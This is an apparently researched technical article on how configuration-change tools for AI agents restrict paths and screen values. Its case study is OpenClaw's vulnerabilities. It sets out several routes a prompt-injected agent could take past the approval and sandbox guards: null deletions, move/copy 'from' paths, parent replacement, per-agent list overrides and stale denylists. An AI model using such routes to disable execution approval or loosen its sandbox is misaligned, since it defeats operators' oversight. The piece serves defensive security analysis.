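# How configuration-change tools for AI agents restrict paths and screen values, and which injections they miss

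## How a model's change description becomes a configuration change

A configuration-change tool lets an AI model alter a program's stored settings. The model writes a change description, a short piece of structured data that names the settings to change and their new values, and ordinary software carries out the change. Developers build these tools into AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on a computer or an online service for a user. The user can then ask in plain words for a longer timeout or a new chat channel. Settings also control which programs an agent may run and whose approval it needs, so the tools usually limit which settings the model may change and what the new values may contain.

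### Why developers offer a tool in place of a shell

The older way to let a model change a setting is to give it a shell, a program that runs text as commands. The developers of Patchloom, a file-editing program for AI agents, say that text replacement tends to leave configuration files with mismatched braces or lost comments, and that the usual Linux commands do not exist on Windows. A structured edit parses the file, changes the value at a named place and writes valid output, and the model does not have to get shell quoting right. Speed is a weaker reason to use structured edits, since Patchloom's own benchmark of 11 tasks took 228.5 seconds in total with them and 233.8 seconds with the agents' built-in editing tools.

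Security is another reason to give the model a configuration-change tool instead of a shell. A shell lets the model do anything the user's account can do, while a configuration-change tool can offer only declarative operations, such as setting, unsetting or merging values. These operations specify the result and contain no commands to run. Using a data format such as JSON does not by itself rule out commands, however. Patchloom also accepts JSON plan files that mix declarative edits with "cmd" fields, which it passes to the host's shell. Its developers warn users to run only plans they trust.

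According to *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model normally requests a tool call by producing structured output, often JSON. An interpreter, a regular deterministic program, reads the output and makes the call. The interpreter has no access to the reason for the request. The model may pass wrong arguments because of confusion or prompt injection, and the paper gives overwritten configuration files as one possible result.

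Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions when it reads material such as an email, a web page or a code repository. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the problem to prompts built in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish supplied input from the developer's instructions.

An attacker who steers a model with a configuration-change tool can make any change the tool permits, and the changes outlast the conversation. Two entries in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describe such changes in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat services. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a prompt-injected model could make lasting changes to command execution, proxy and encryption settings,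 and credential forwarding. OSV's *OpenClaw* adds sandbox policy, plugins and the program's own authentication, in versions before 2026.4.20. It gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.0 and classes it as a bypass of the guard between model and operator. The attacker needs a model that already has access to the owner-only tool. OpenClaw's agents no longer have a general write action. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that the program now maps their requests to typed operations, which are named operations with fixed fields.

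### Two ways to write down the same change

Take an invented backup service with this configuration:

```json
{
  "backup": {
    "label": "weekly",
    "note": "old server",
    "program": "archiver"
  },
  "approval": { "ask": "always" }
}
```

The owner asks the model to label the backups "monthly" and to drop the note. Each setting has an address called its path. In dotted notation, the paths for these two settings are `backup.label` and `backup.note`.

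One common format for the change description is the one that Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, specified as the internet standard RFC 7396. A merge patch imitates the document it modifies and contains only the parts that change:

```json
{ "backup": { "label": "monthly", "note": null } }
```

The algorithm processes each object in the patch one member at a time. If a member's value is null, the algorithm removes that member from the target. Otherwise, it applies the same steps to the member's value. When it reaches a value that isn't an object, it replaces the corresponding value in the target. In this example, the resulting configuration has the new label and no note, while `backup.program` and `approval.ask` are unchanged.

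A merge patch contains no list of paths, so the tool must work them out from the nesting. Arrays can only be replaced whole, so a patch can shorten a list of forbidden tools by supplying a shorter list. A null value deletes a setting and leaves no string to inspect. Deletion can loosen a rule, because a program falls back to its default when a setting is missing. For example, OpenClaw has a setting that controls whether an agent may send messages across chat providers, and according to OpenClaw the default is true. If an owner had set it to false, a patch that changed it to null would remove the restriction.

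Hoffman and Snell leave it to the server to judge whether a change is appropriate and whether the sender may request it, and they exclude the method from the specification. A tool can therefore follow the standard exactly without having any protection.

The other format is older. Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*, specified it as RFC 6902. A JSON Patch is a list of operations, each with a path in slash notation:

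```json
[
  { "op": "test", "path": "/backup/label", "value": "weekly" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/backup/label", "value": "monthly" },
  { "op": "remove", "path": "/backup/note" }
]
```

A patch can use six operations. "Add" inserts a value, or overwrites the old one if the setting already exists. "Remove" deletes a setting, and "replace" changes the value of one that must already exist. "Test" compares the current value with an expected one and changes nothing. "Move" and "copy" take a value from elsewhere in the document. The operations run in order, each on the result of the previous one, and if any of them fails, the whole patch counts as failed. In the example, the test protects the owner against a patch the model wrote from an outdated copy of the configuration.

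"Move" and "copy" carry a second path, in a field named "from", and a tool that checks only the "path" field leaves it unguarded. Consider these two operations:

```json
[
  { "op": "move", "from": "/approval/ask", "path": "/backup/label" },
  { "op": "copy", "from": "/backup/note", "path": "/backup/program" }
]
```

The first operation, a move, writes to a label, which the model is allowed to change. It also removes `approval.ask`, because a move removes the value at the "from" location and then adds it at the target. The second operation, a copy, has no "value" field, so a check on the strings in the patch has nothing to examine, even though the operation copies free text from a note into a setting that names a program. The "from" location also determines what a patch can read, so a copy can put a stored password into a setting that the agent displays. OpenClaw's documentation describes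 a similar feature in its file-editing tool, where a "Move to" line inside an update names a second file path.

In both formats, a patch can also change a protected path by replacing its parent. For example, a patch that replaces `/backup` with a complete new object sets `backup.program` without naming that path. One remedy is to apply the patch to a copy in memory and compare the old and new values at every protected path. The copy has to go through the same merge as the real write, which may differ from the standard one. OpenClaw, for example, merges arrays of objects by their "id" fields, according to its *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, whereas RFC 7396 would replace each array whole.

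### Checking, merging and saving

After the model writes the merge patch for the backup label, the tool parses it and rejects it if it is not valid JSON. The tool then works out which paths the patch would change, checks those paths and the new values, merges the patch into the current configuration and saves the result. Some tools merge before they check. Four kinds of check are common.

| Check | What it examines | Question it settles |
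| --- | --- | --- |
| Path allowlist | The path | Is this one of the only settings the model may change? |
| Path denylist | The path | Is this one of the settings the model may not change? |
| Character screen | The string | Does it contain a character that an interpreter might treat as syntax? |
| Schema validation | The value, at its path | Does it have the type, format or range that the program expects there? |

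Allowlists and denylists differ most when a new release adds a setting. An allowlist fails closed, meaning it blocks anything not explicitly permitted, so the new setting can't be changed until a developer adds it to the list. Under a denylist, the setting is writable until somebody notices that it is dangerous.

A character screen usually targets shell metacharacters, such as the semicolon and the dollar sign, which a shell treats as syntax. It can also block or alter legitimate values. MITRE's *CWE-78*, the catalogue's entry on operating-system command injection, gives the example of an email subject line, where people do write semicolons and a program that strips them no longer stores what the user meant. Schema validation checks a value against what the particular setting accepts. If a setting accepts only "red" or "blue", a schema rejects "boat", which any character screen would accept.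 But a schema also accepts a dangerous value if it is well formed, such as "off" for an `approval.ask` setting that accepts "always" and "off".

The word "monthly" passes all of these checks, as does the null on an optional note, provided that both paths are open to the model. The tool then merges the changes into the configuration. OpenClaw takes extra precautions at this step in its interface for programs that edit its configuration. The caller first fetches the current configuration with its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and sends the hash back with the patch. If the configuration has changed in the meantime, OpenClaw refuses the write. It also refuses a patch that removes entries from an array unless the caller lists that array in a field named "replacePaths". According to OpenClaw, this prevents an incomplete copy of the configuration from wiping out allowlists. Because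 the caller fills in the field, the rule catches accidental deletions but does little to stop deliberate ones.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes safeguards for saving the file. The program saves atomically by finishing a new file and then renaming it onto the old one. It also blocks writes that would shrink the file by more than half, unless the caller has explicitly allowed a destructive change. These safeguards protect the file from damage, but they don't check what a well-formed setting will do.

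The consumer comes last. This is the program that later reads the stored setting and acts on it. In the invented service, it is the nightly backup job, which reads "monthly" and puts it in the name of an archive. The consumer may be the program that owns the file or a different one, and it may read the setting at once, after a restart or hours later. OpenClaw's replies distinguish between saving a change and applying it. Its "config.set" call confirms only that the change is on disk. For changes that need no restart, "config.patch" waits until the running program has applied them before it replies.

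### What a shell does with a string

A program that reads a stored string can start other programs in two ways, and which one it uses largely determines whether the string can turn into a command.

The first way is to build one line of text and pass it to a shell, as with `system()` in C. The shell splits the line at spaces, takes the first word as the program and the rest as its arguments, and acts on metacharacters. For example, a semicolon ends one command and begins the next, and a dollar sign inserts the value of a variable. The second way is to give the operating system the program and its arguments as a list, as with `execve()` in C, so that the boundaries between arguments are already fixed.

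Security guidance from the cloud-software project OpenStack, OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely*, uses the network program ping to show the difference. With an inert placeholder in the value, the two forms look like this:

```text
One string:  ping -c 1 example.org; PLACEHOLDER
A list:      ["ping", "-c", "1", "example.org; PLACEHOLDER"]
```

In the first form, the shell runs ping and then tries to run PLACEHOLDER. In the second, no shell parses the semicolon, so ping receives the whole string as one host name and fails to find it. This protection can fail on Windows. As zooba, in *[doc] subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception*, pointed out to Python's developers, Windows itself may start a shell when the program in the list is a batch file, and that shell then parses the arguments.

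The string form of the example is command injection, which makes an interpreter treat part of a data value as a command. The interpreter need not be a shell. MITRE cautions that many products and protocols have their own command languages, and that their developers may not realise these are open to the same attack. A screen that checks only for shell metacharacters cannot be relied on to stop injection into these languages.

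Argument injection makes a program do something unintended through the options passed to it, without changing which program runs. MITRE's *CWE-88* gives the example of a script that lists a file whose name comes from an outside source. The script allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in the name, so the name can't start a second command. However, `-aR` passes this check, and the listing program parses it as two options and prints the whole directory tree.

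Argument lists, which MITRE rates as a highly effective defence here, prevent a value that contains spaces from splitting into several arguments. But a value with a leading hyphen still reaches the receiving program intact as one element of the list, and the program reads it as an option. MITRE's other remedies address that case. The script can require the value to start with a letter or digit, or it can put a bare `--` before the value, which many programs treat as the end of their options.

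An attacker needs no injection trick to exploit a command-bearing setting, which is one whose legitimate value is a program or command that the consumer will run. The invented service's `backup.program` is an example, and a real one is OpenClaw's `cliPath`, which holds the location of a program. MITRE treats this as a second variety of command injection, in which outside input selects the entire program. Its example is code that reads a script's name from a system property and executes that script. Whoever controls the property can point it at a different script, whose name may contain only letters.

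### The time between the check and the effect

Suppose the backup job runs `archiver` followed by the label. The table shows three labels under three versions of that job. The last version only prints the label in a report.

| Stored label | Job builds a shell string | Job passes an argument list | Job prints the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `monthly` | One argument | One argument | Text |
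| `monthly; PLACEHOLDER` | Two commands | One argument with an odd name | Text |
| `--PLACEHOLDER` | An option | An option | Text |

A character screen in the configuration-change tool would reject the second label, even though that label is harmless both to the job that prints its label and to the job that uses an argument list. The screen would accept the third label, which is risky for the job that uses an argument list, unless it also checked for leading hyphens.

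When the tool checks a value, it has only the string. The string's effect depends on the consumer, the program that later reads it, and the consumer can change after the check. For example, a new release may start passing an old label to a shell. MITRE advises developers who combine data from several sources to validate the combined result, because pieces that are acceptable alone may break the rules together. A stored setting is first combined with other data inside the consumer, after the tool has checked it.

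## OpenClaw's character screen for program names

The gateway is the central process of OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant, and runs continuously. It receives messages from chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, passes them to a language model, runs the tools the model calls and sends back the answers. It also manages the configuration, and other programs can change settings through its WebSocket interface, a two-way network connection that stays open.

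In early 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that let a stored setting become a shell command, listed as CVE-2026-25593 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6548* (2026) credits Hackerman70000 with the discovery. The flaw was possible because OpenClaw didn't screen the characters in program names. A function of about forty lines in its source code, `isSafeExecutableValue`, performs this check.

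### How a program name became a command

The flaw was in the setting `cliPath`. OpenClaw uses separate command-line programs to reach some chat services, and `cliPath` holds the name or location of the program to run. A Mac owner might set it to `imsg`, which sends and reads iMessages.

OpenClaw's advisory, which the GCVE vulnerability database reproduces as *GHSA-G55J-C2V4-PJCG* (2026), gives the technical causes. The gateway's `config.apply` call accepted raw JSON and wrote it to disk after schema validation. Nothing restricted `cliPath` to safe program names or file paths. OpenClaw later used a shell to look for the program on the machine, a step the advisory calls command discovery.

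The advisory doesn't print the line that the shell received. A common way to look up a program is to put its name after `command -v`, which prints the program's location. With that form and an inert placeholder, the two cases look like this:

```text
Stored value           Line that the shell runs
imsg                   command -v imsg
imsg; PLACEHOLDER      command -v imsg; PLACEHOLDER
```

In the second case, the shell ends the lookup at the semicolon and then runs PLACEHOLDER as a new command. This happens even if `imsg` isn't installed, because a semicolon starts the next command whether or not the previous one succeeded. The new command runs under the gateway's user account, so it can access whatever the gateway can.

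Schema validation accepted `imsg; PLACEHOLDER` because the value is a string, which was all the schema required. A program's location differs from one machine to the next, so developers can't list the permitted values as they can for a setting that accepts only "red" or "blue". A schema can include a stricter rule for a particular setting, but according to the advisory, `cliPath` had no such rule.

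MITRE's catalogue entry, *OpenClaw Affected by Unauthenticated Local RCE via WebSocket config.apply* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10. An attacker had to be on the same machine already but needed no account and no action from the owner. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation in the assessment it added on 9 February 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026) lists every release before 2026.1.20 as affected and does not identify the release that introduced the flaw.

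### Authentication and the value

The catalogue entry assigns the flaw to two classes of weakness. Missing authentication let an unknown program write settings, and operating-system command injection let a particular setting become a command. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026) adds a third class, improper input validation, which describes the missing rule for `cliPath`. For owners who couldn't upgrade, OpenClaw's advisory recommended switching on `gateway.auth` to address the missing authentication and avoiding custom `cliPath` values to address the command injection.

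It is harder to say when each part of the fix arrived. The advisory lists upgrading as the remedy but doesn't identify a code change. OpenClaw's release notes for 2026.1.20 include one change to access and one to the checking of values. The gateway began to require authorization for restarts that another process triggers with a system signal, so that nobody could use a restart to bypass the controls on configuration. It also began to reject invalid or unknown configuration entries and to refuse to start while any remained. A general authentication requirement seems to have come later. On 26 January, after the fixed version came out, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, committed a change described as requiring gateway authentication by default.

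The screen is probably part of the 2026.1.20 fix, on the side that checks values. According to the advisory, OpenClaw did not limit `cliPath` to "safe executable names/paths", and `isSafeExecutableValue` tests for that. This is an inference from the wording, since the advisory doesn't mention the function or give a date for it. `cliPath` is the only setting that the advisory connects with the missing check.

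Authentication matters even when the attacker is local. Connections that appeared to come from the gateway's own machine could receive automatic trust, according to the security documentation that the project published in January 2026 under its earlier name, Moltbot. Any process on the machine could make such a connection, including one running under a different user account with fewer rights. OSV's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m* describes authenticated gateway callers as "trusted operators by design" in the project's present trust model. An authenticated caller who sets `cliPath` to an unusual program is therefore using a power that such callers are meant to have.

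The screen is still useful when authentication is on, because authentication can fail. In February 2026 Oasis Security reported that a malicious website could get past the gateway's authentication by guessing, because the gateway did not limit repeated attempts from the machine it ran on. OpenClaw fixed that flaw in version 2026.2.26. An authenticated program can also pass on a value that somebody else chose, as an agent does after a prompt injection. A separate guard on agent-made changes determines whether an agent can write `cliPath` at all.

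### The tests in order

The function takes one string and returns true or false. It makes a copy of the string without the spaces or line breaks at either end, and then runs these tests on the copy until one of them decides:

```text
1. Is the string empty?                              reject
2. Does it contain a NUL character?                  reject
3. Does it contain a line break?                     reject
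4. Does it contain any of  ; & | ` $ < >             reject
5. Does it contain a single or double quote?         reject
6. Does it look like a file path?                    ACCEPT
7. Does it start with a hyphen?                      reject
8. Does it consist only of letters, digits,
   dots, underscores, plus signs and hyphens?        accept; otherwise reject
```

A NUL is a character with the value zero. Much system software written in C treats it as the end of a string, so a checker could examine a whole string while the operating system acts only on the part before the NUL. A line break ends a shell command, much as a semicolon does. The fourth test covers the most damaging shell metacharacters. Semicolons, ampersands and pipes can start another command, backticks and dollar signs can insert the output of one, and angle brackets redirect input and output to files. If the consumer has put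 its own quotes around the value, a quote inside the value can close them early.

The function trims a value before checking it for line breaks, so a value that ends in a line break passes. The function returns only a yes or no, not the trimmed copy, and the original value still contains the line break. Whether this matters depends on the calling code, which may also trim the value.

The sixth test accepts any string that looks like a file path, without running the last two tests. A string looks like a file path if it starts with a dot or a tilde, or if it contains a slash or a backslash anywhere. The test also checks for Windows drive letters, but this check is redundant because it requires a slash or backslash after the colon.

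The function screens bare names more strictly than file paths. For a bare name such as `imsg`, the final pattern allows only listed characters. It would reject every character that tests 2 to 5 reject, so those tests are redundant for bare names. For a file path, the function relies on tests 2 to 5 alone, which check for forbidden characters and let through any character not on their list.

Here are seven strings with the test that decides each one:

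| String | Result | Deciding test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `imsg` | Passes | 8: only permitted characters |
| `/usr/local/bin/imsg` | Passes | 6: looks like a file path |
| `imsg; x` | Fails | 4: contains a semicolon |
| `/tmp/imsg` | Passes | 6: looks like a file path |
| `/opt/my tool` | Passes | 6: looks like a file path |
| `-x` | Fails | 7: starts with a hyphen |
| `-x=/a` | Passes | 6: contains a slash, so test 7 never runs |

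Accepting the last string looks like an oversight. The hyphen test is meant to reject values that another program could read as an option, but any value containing a slash skips it. Moving the hyphen test ahead of the file path test would fix this, but it would also reject the rare relative file path that starts with a hyphen. An owner could still write such a path with `./` in front.

The harm `-x=/a` can do depends on how OpenClaw uses it. If OpenClaw runs it as a program, the operating system looks for a file of that name, most likely finds none, and reports an error. If OpenClaw passes it to a lookup program, that program may read it as an option, which is argument injection. This risk is plausible because command discovery is a lookup, though the advisory doesn't report any such attack.

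### The case for a simple screen

The screen stops the attack in the advisory. Command injection through `cliPath` needed a character that would end the lookup command or insert another one, and the screen rejects all the obvious ones. The developers needed only a few short patterns and no new dependency, and owners can write normal values as before.

The character screen also gives the same answer on every machine. An owner can prepare a configuration before installing the program it names, or use a laptop to check a configuration meant for a server. A check that opened the file would fail in both cases. For a related check on command arguments, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives another reason to look only at the text. If the answer depended on whether a file existed, a caller could guess file names and learn from the answers which files are on the machine.

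OpenClaw could instead take the shell out of command discovery and search the relevant directories itself. A semicolon would then be treated as part of a file name, and the search would find no such file. This is the better repair for the lookup, because it doesn't depend on anyone listing the dangerous characters. (The advisory doesn't say whether 2026.1.20 made this change too.) However, it repairs only the current lookup code, and code that uses the stored value can change. For example, the 2026.1.20 release notes say the developers switched on shell mode for some program starts on Windows to get around an error when building the user interface, though that change didn't involve `cliPath`. Screening the stored value gives some protection against changes like that.

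### Characters that the screen lets through

For file paths, the screen permits spaces, wildcards, percent signs and parentheses. It has to allow spaces and parentheses because many ordinary Windows programs are installed under `C:\Program Files (x86)`.

Spaces in a program name are harmless as long as the code that uses the value gives the operating system an exact program name and a list of arguments. `/opt/my tool` then means one file whose name contains a space. If the code instead builds a shell command without quoting the value, the shell splits it at the space and runs `/opt/my` with the argument `tool`. This runs a different program, though nobody has injected a command in the usual sense. A longer value could pass options to the program in the same way.

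An asterisk in the stored value, as in `/opt/*/imsg`, causes a different problem. A Unix shell replaces an unquoted asterisk with whatever matches on the disk, so which program runs depends on the directories that exist under `/opt` when the shell runs the command. Someone who can create a directory there may be able to change which program runs without editing the configuration. Without a shell, the asterisk is an ordinary character and the lookup probably fails.

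The Windows command interpreter replaces a name between percent signs with the value of that environment variable. The screen blocks the dollar sign, which does the same job in a Unix shell, but it accepts `%PLACEHOLDER%\imsg` because the backslash exempts the value from the pattern for bare names. A bare `%PLACEHOLDER%` fails because that pattern doesn't allow percent signs. The function applies the same rules on every operating system, and its list of metacharacters fits a Unix shell better than the Windows interpreter.

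### When the checker and the shell disagree

A flaw in another part of OpenClaw shows that this kind of mismatch happens in practice. When an agent asks to run a command on the host machine, OpenClaw can compare the command with an allowlist of programs. It also lets some small text-processing programs, such as `head` and `tail`, run without an allowlist entry. These "safe bins" are meant to process only text that another program feeds them, so OpenClaw rejects arguments that name files.

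In versions before 2026.2.14, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026), OpenClaw checked the arguments as the agent had written them and then gave the command to a real shell. The shell expanded wildcards and variables, so the program received arguments that no check had covered. With invented file names, it worked like this:

```text
What OpenClaw checked:       head *
What the program received:   head notes.txt plan.txt
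```

An asterisk doesn't look like a file name, so it passed the check. The shell then replaced it with the names of the files in the directory before running `head`, which printed the beginning of each file. References to the `HOME` variable worked in a similar way. An agent could use this flaw to read local files without requesting approval. It affected only setups that ran commands in allowlist mode on the gateway or a connected machine. By default, OpenClaw ran commands in a sandbox.

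According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software now forces the shell to treat these arguments as literal text, so the program receives the same characters that the checker examined. The developers therefore don't have to predict which characters the shell might change. Forbidding the asterisk and the dollar sign would have been awkward for a program such as `grep`, which searches text for patterns, because both characters have ordinary meanings in a search pattern.

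Treating arguments as literal text doesn't help with a program that has a powerful language of its own. OpenClaw therefore never accepts `awk`, `sed` or `jq` as safe bins, whatever their arguments. `jq`, a program for processing JSON, can read environment data and load code from other files. The default list used to include `jq`, `grep` and `sort`, but it no longer includes any of them.

Later advisories report the same general problem with wrapper programs and combined shell options, where OpenClaw approved one reading of a command and the machine ran another. These advisories are OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026), GitLab's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026), the last of which is from July 2026.

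### A safe spelling and a trusted program

Even if the checker and the consumer interpret every character the same way, the screen doesn't check the program itself. It accepts both `/usr/local/bin/imsg` and `/tmp/imsg`, although any user on a typical Unix system can create files in `/tmp`.

The attacker in CVE-2026-25593 is a process on the same machine with no OpenClaw credentials. If the screen were in place but authentication were still off, the process could no longer store a value with a semicolon, but it could put its own program in `/tmp` and store that file path. OpenClaw would then run the program under the gateway's account when it next used the setting. The screen blocks the injection, but stopping this attacker from running code requires authentication or a check on the program.

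A bare name has a related weakness. When a consumer starts `imsg` without specifying a directory, the system searches the directories listed in the PATH environment variable (unrelated to a setting's path) and runs the first match. Somebody can therefore change which program runs without changing the stored string, by putting another `imsg` in an earlier directory or altering the list.

OpenClaw's developers needed several releases to address this problem in safe bins. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25457* (2026) describes the first version, in which OpenClaw accepted a program based on its name and the form of its arguments, without requiring it to be in a trusted directory. An attacker who could influence PATH before the gateway started could run a planted program under an approved name. The developers released a fix in version 2026.2.19.

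It was incomplete. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25479*, OpenClaw still trusted directories taken from PATH and still started the program through the shell by a name that could lead to a different file. In version 2026.2.22, the developers stopped trusting PATH for this purpose and made the shell run the exact file that the check had found. The same release fixed a similar flaw on macOS. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32016* (2026), an allowlist entry consisting only of a program's name also matched a local file with that name, so an entry for `echo` covered `./echo`.

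Miggo's *GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2* reports that the default list of trusted directories included some managed by users or package managers. Anyone able to write to those directories could add a program with an approved name. The advisory rates this as medium severity because the attacker needs write access first. The fix, in version 2026.2.24, limits the default list to `/bin` and `/usr/bin`.

By that standard, the ordinary-looking `/usr/local/bin/imsg` isn't trusted either. OpenClaw's documentation lists `/usr/local/bin` among the directories that an owner has to add by hand before safe bins can run from them. This is a drawback of checking the program as well as the spelling, because most software that people install themselves ends up in such directories.

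For commands that need approval, OpenClaw now also records which file the approval covers. It stores the file's real location, after following any links, and adds a hash of the contents if the file is writable. It checks again just before launch and refuses to run the command if the name now leads to a different file, including a new one earlier in PATH.

OpenClaw documents these protections for commands that an agent asks to run, and they would be harder to apply to `cliPath`. An approval request expires after 30 minutes by default, while a setting may stay in place for years. A hash stored next to `cliPath` would stop matching the first time the owner updated the program, and OpenClaw would have to ask the owner to confirm the new version or accept it without checking. A rule about directories would still work after updates, but the list of extra trusted directories is itself a setting,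 `tools.exec.safeBinTrustedDirs`. A client that could write both settings could add its own directory to the list and then set `cliPath` to a program inside it, using two values that contain no suspicious characters.

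## OpenClaw's list of paths an agent may change

By mid-April 2026, an OpenClaw agent could not add any directory to `tools.exec.safeBinTrustedDirs`. A guard worked out what the configuration would look like after an agent's change and refused the change if any setting on its denylist, including this one, had a new value. The guard didn't examine the characters in the value, so it refused even a directory with an ordinary-looking name.

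The guard was part of the `gateway` tool, which OpenClaw gave its agents for changing configuration. It did not check commands from the owner or from other programs with gateway credentials, because OpenClaw trusts both. By September 2026, the developers had lengthened the denylist, replaced it with an allowlist and then removed the tool's ability to write settings.

### Six protected paths

Until late March 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026), an OpenClaw agent could use `config.patch` to silently disable execution approval, the step in which a person confirms a command before it runs.

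The maintainers fixed this on 27 March and released the fix in version 2026.3.28. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32321* (2026) includes their assessment, in which they decided not to use OpenClaw's trust model as a reason to close the report. They could have argued that an agent is a trusted operator, like any other authenticated caller, because it acts through the owner's access. By accepting the report, they treated the agent as a separate party whose changes need checking.

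The guard probably dates from this fix, since the setting for execution approval comes first on its list. In mid-April, OpenClaw's source code named six protected paths, all of them settings for running commands:

| Path | What the setting controls |
| --- | --- |
| `tools.exec.ask` | When OpenClaw asks a person before running a command |
| `tools.exec.security` | Which commands may run: none, those on an allowlist, or all |
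| `tools.exec.safeBins` | Which text-processing programs may run without an allowlist entry |
| `tools.exec.safeBinProfiles` | Which arguments those programs may take |
| `tools.exec.safeBinTrustedDirs` | Which directories those programs may run from |
| `tools.exec.strictInlineEval` | Whether code passed directly to an interpreter always needs approval |

The tool had two write actions. `config.patch` merged a patch into the configuration, and `config.apply` replaced the whole configuration. For both actions, the tool took these steps:

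1. It fetched the current configuration and its hash from the gateway.
2. It parsed the model's text and refused anything that wasn't an object.
3. It built the configuration that would result. For `config.patch`, it merged the patch into a copy.
4. It compared the old and new values at the six paths and refused the change if any of them differed.
5. It listed the dangerous flags that were on in each version and refused the change if the new version had an extra one.
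6. It sent the model's original text to the gateway, which carried out the real change.

A flag in the fifth step is an on-off setting that weakens security. The guard used the same list of flags as OpenClaw's security audit command, so the developers had only one list to maintain. Some settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration reference* include a warning in their names, such as `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`.

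An agent could switch a dangerous flag off but not on. It couldn't change a protected path, even to make a rule stricter. If the owner had already switched on a dangerous flag, the agent could still make unrelated changes.

The guard let an agent change `cliPath`, which names a program for OpenClaw to run, because that setting is neither one of the six paths nor an on-off setting. Only schema validation and `isSafeExecutableValue`, OpenClaw's character screen for program names, then checked the value.

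### Comparing configurations

A simpler guard that searched the patch for the names of protected settings would miss a change to their parent, such as setting `tools.exec` to null. It would also have to anticipate different spellings of the same name, because OpenClaw accepts JSON5, a looser form of JSON that allows comments and unquoted names, and a patch can write letters in a name as escape codes. The tool removes these differences when it parses and merges the patch.

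OpenClaw's command settings can also appear under an older name, `tools.bash`. If the guard found no value at `tools.exec.ask`, it checked `tools.bash.ask` instead, so an agent couldn't get around the guard by using the old name when the new one had no value.

Comparing results also works for `config.apply`, where the model has to supply the entire configuration, including the protected settings. A text search would refuse every such request, but the comparison accepts it if the protected values are unchanged. It also detects when the model omits a protected setting.

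The comparison is reliable only if the guard's copy matches what the gateway later saves. OpenClaw merges lists of objects by their "id" fields, unlike the standard merge patch, and the guard's merge did the same. But if somebody edits the settings after the guard's check, the gateway may merge the patch into a different configuration from the one the guard checked.

Suppose an owner has set `tools.exec.ask` to "off" for a test. An agent submits a complete configuration that also contains "off", and the guard finds no difference. The owner then restores the stricter value before the agent's request reaches the gateway. If the gateway saved the request as submitted, it would turn approval off again.

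The `baseHash` field prevents this. It carries the configuration hash that the gateway checks before a write, so the gateway would reject the agent's outdated request. OpenClaw requires the field for both write actions once a configuration file exists. In the agent's tool, the model could supply the hash itself. If it didn't, the tool used the hash it had just fetched.

An agent that can read the configuration can obtain the correct hash for any change, so a correct hash doesn't show that the change is safe or that the sender is allowed to make it.

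### A change inside a list

OpenClaw can run several agents with different rules. In the configuration format of spring 2026, each agent had an entry in a list, `agents.list`, and the owner could give an entry its own sandbox policy, which determines how far OpenClaw isolates that agent's tools from the machine. The following example is simplified, and "strict" and "loose" stand in for real values:

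```json5
// Current configuration
{
  tools: { exec: { ask: "strict" } },
  agents: {
    list: [
      { id: "home", sandbox: { mode: "strict" } },
      { id: "work", sandbox: { mode: "strict" } }
    ]
  }
}

// Patch from an agent
{ agents: { list: [ { id: "work", sandbox: { mode: "loose" } } ] } }
```

The guard merges the patch into its copy by "id", so the entry for `work` gets the loose sandbox and the entry for `home` doesn't change. It then compares the six paths and finds no differences, because `tools.exec.ask` is "strict" in both versions and the other five paths are unset in both. The patch also doesn't turn on any dangerous flags, so the guard allows it. The gateway saves the patch, and the `work` agent has a looser sandbox from then on.

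Adding a path for the sandbox setting to the denylist wouldn't have fixed this. The function that looked up paths followed them one name at a time and returned no value if the path continued into a list. For a path inside `agents.list`, it would have returned nothing for both the old and new configurations, and the guard would have treated the two results as equal. The function could read `agents.list` as a whole, but protecting the whole list would have stopped an agent from changing any setting for any agent, including the nicknames an agent answers to in a group chat.

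The guard also compared stored values, but an agent runs under a combination of global settings and its own. According to OpenClaw's account of its messaging rules, a value set for one agent overrides the global value, and the agent inherits whatever its entry leaves out. If a command setting works the same way, a patch can loosen it for one agent while the protected global value remains unchanged. A stronger guard would compare every agent's combined settings before and after the change. It would need to combine them with the same code as the running program, or the two could produce different results.

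### The longer denylist

OpenClaw's developers fixed the per-agent gap in version 2026.4.20. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, the new guard protected more paths and covered both per-agent overrides and patches to list entries. The developers probably wrote new comparison code for this, because the security company Miggo, which analysed the next fix, mentions a helper function called `isProtectedPathEqual` that the mid-April code doesn't contain.

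The advisory also shows how much the six paths had left open. Apart from sandbox policy, plugins and the gateway's own authentication, an agent could change these:

- hook routing, which decides which agent handles a request from an outside service
- the configuration of MCP servers, which are separate programs or services that supply tools to an agent
- the policy against server-side request forgery, which keeps the agent's browser away from addresses on a private network
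- filesystem hardening, which limits the files that tools can reach

Several of these settings can cause code to run without any change under `tools.exec`. Plugins run inside the gateway's process, so enabling one runs its code with the gateway's rights. An MCP server entry can name a program for OpenClaw to start.

The longer denylist was still incomplete. Version 2026.4.23, three days later by its number, fixed the same guard again. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the developers maintained the denylist by hand and that it had fallen behind the configuration schema. An agent could still change settings such as those for memory and indexing, the addresses to which OpenClaw sends telemetry, and controls on the operator's policies.

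### How a schema outgrows a denylist

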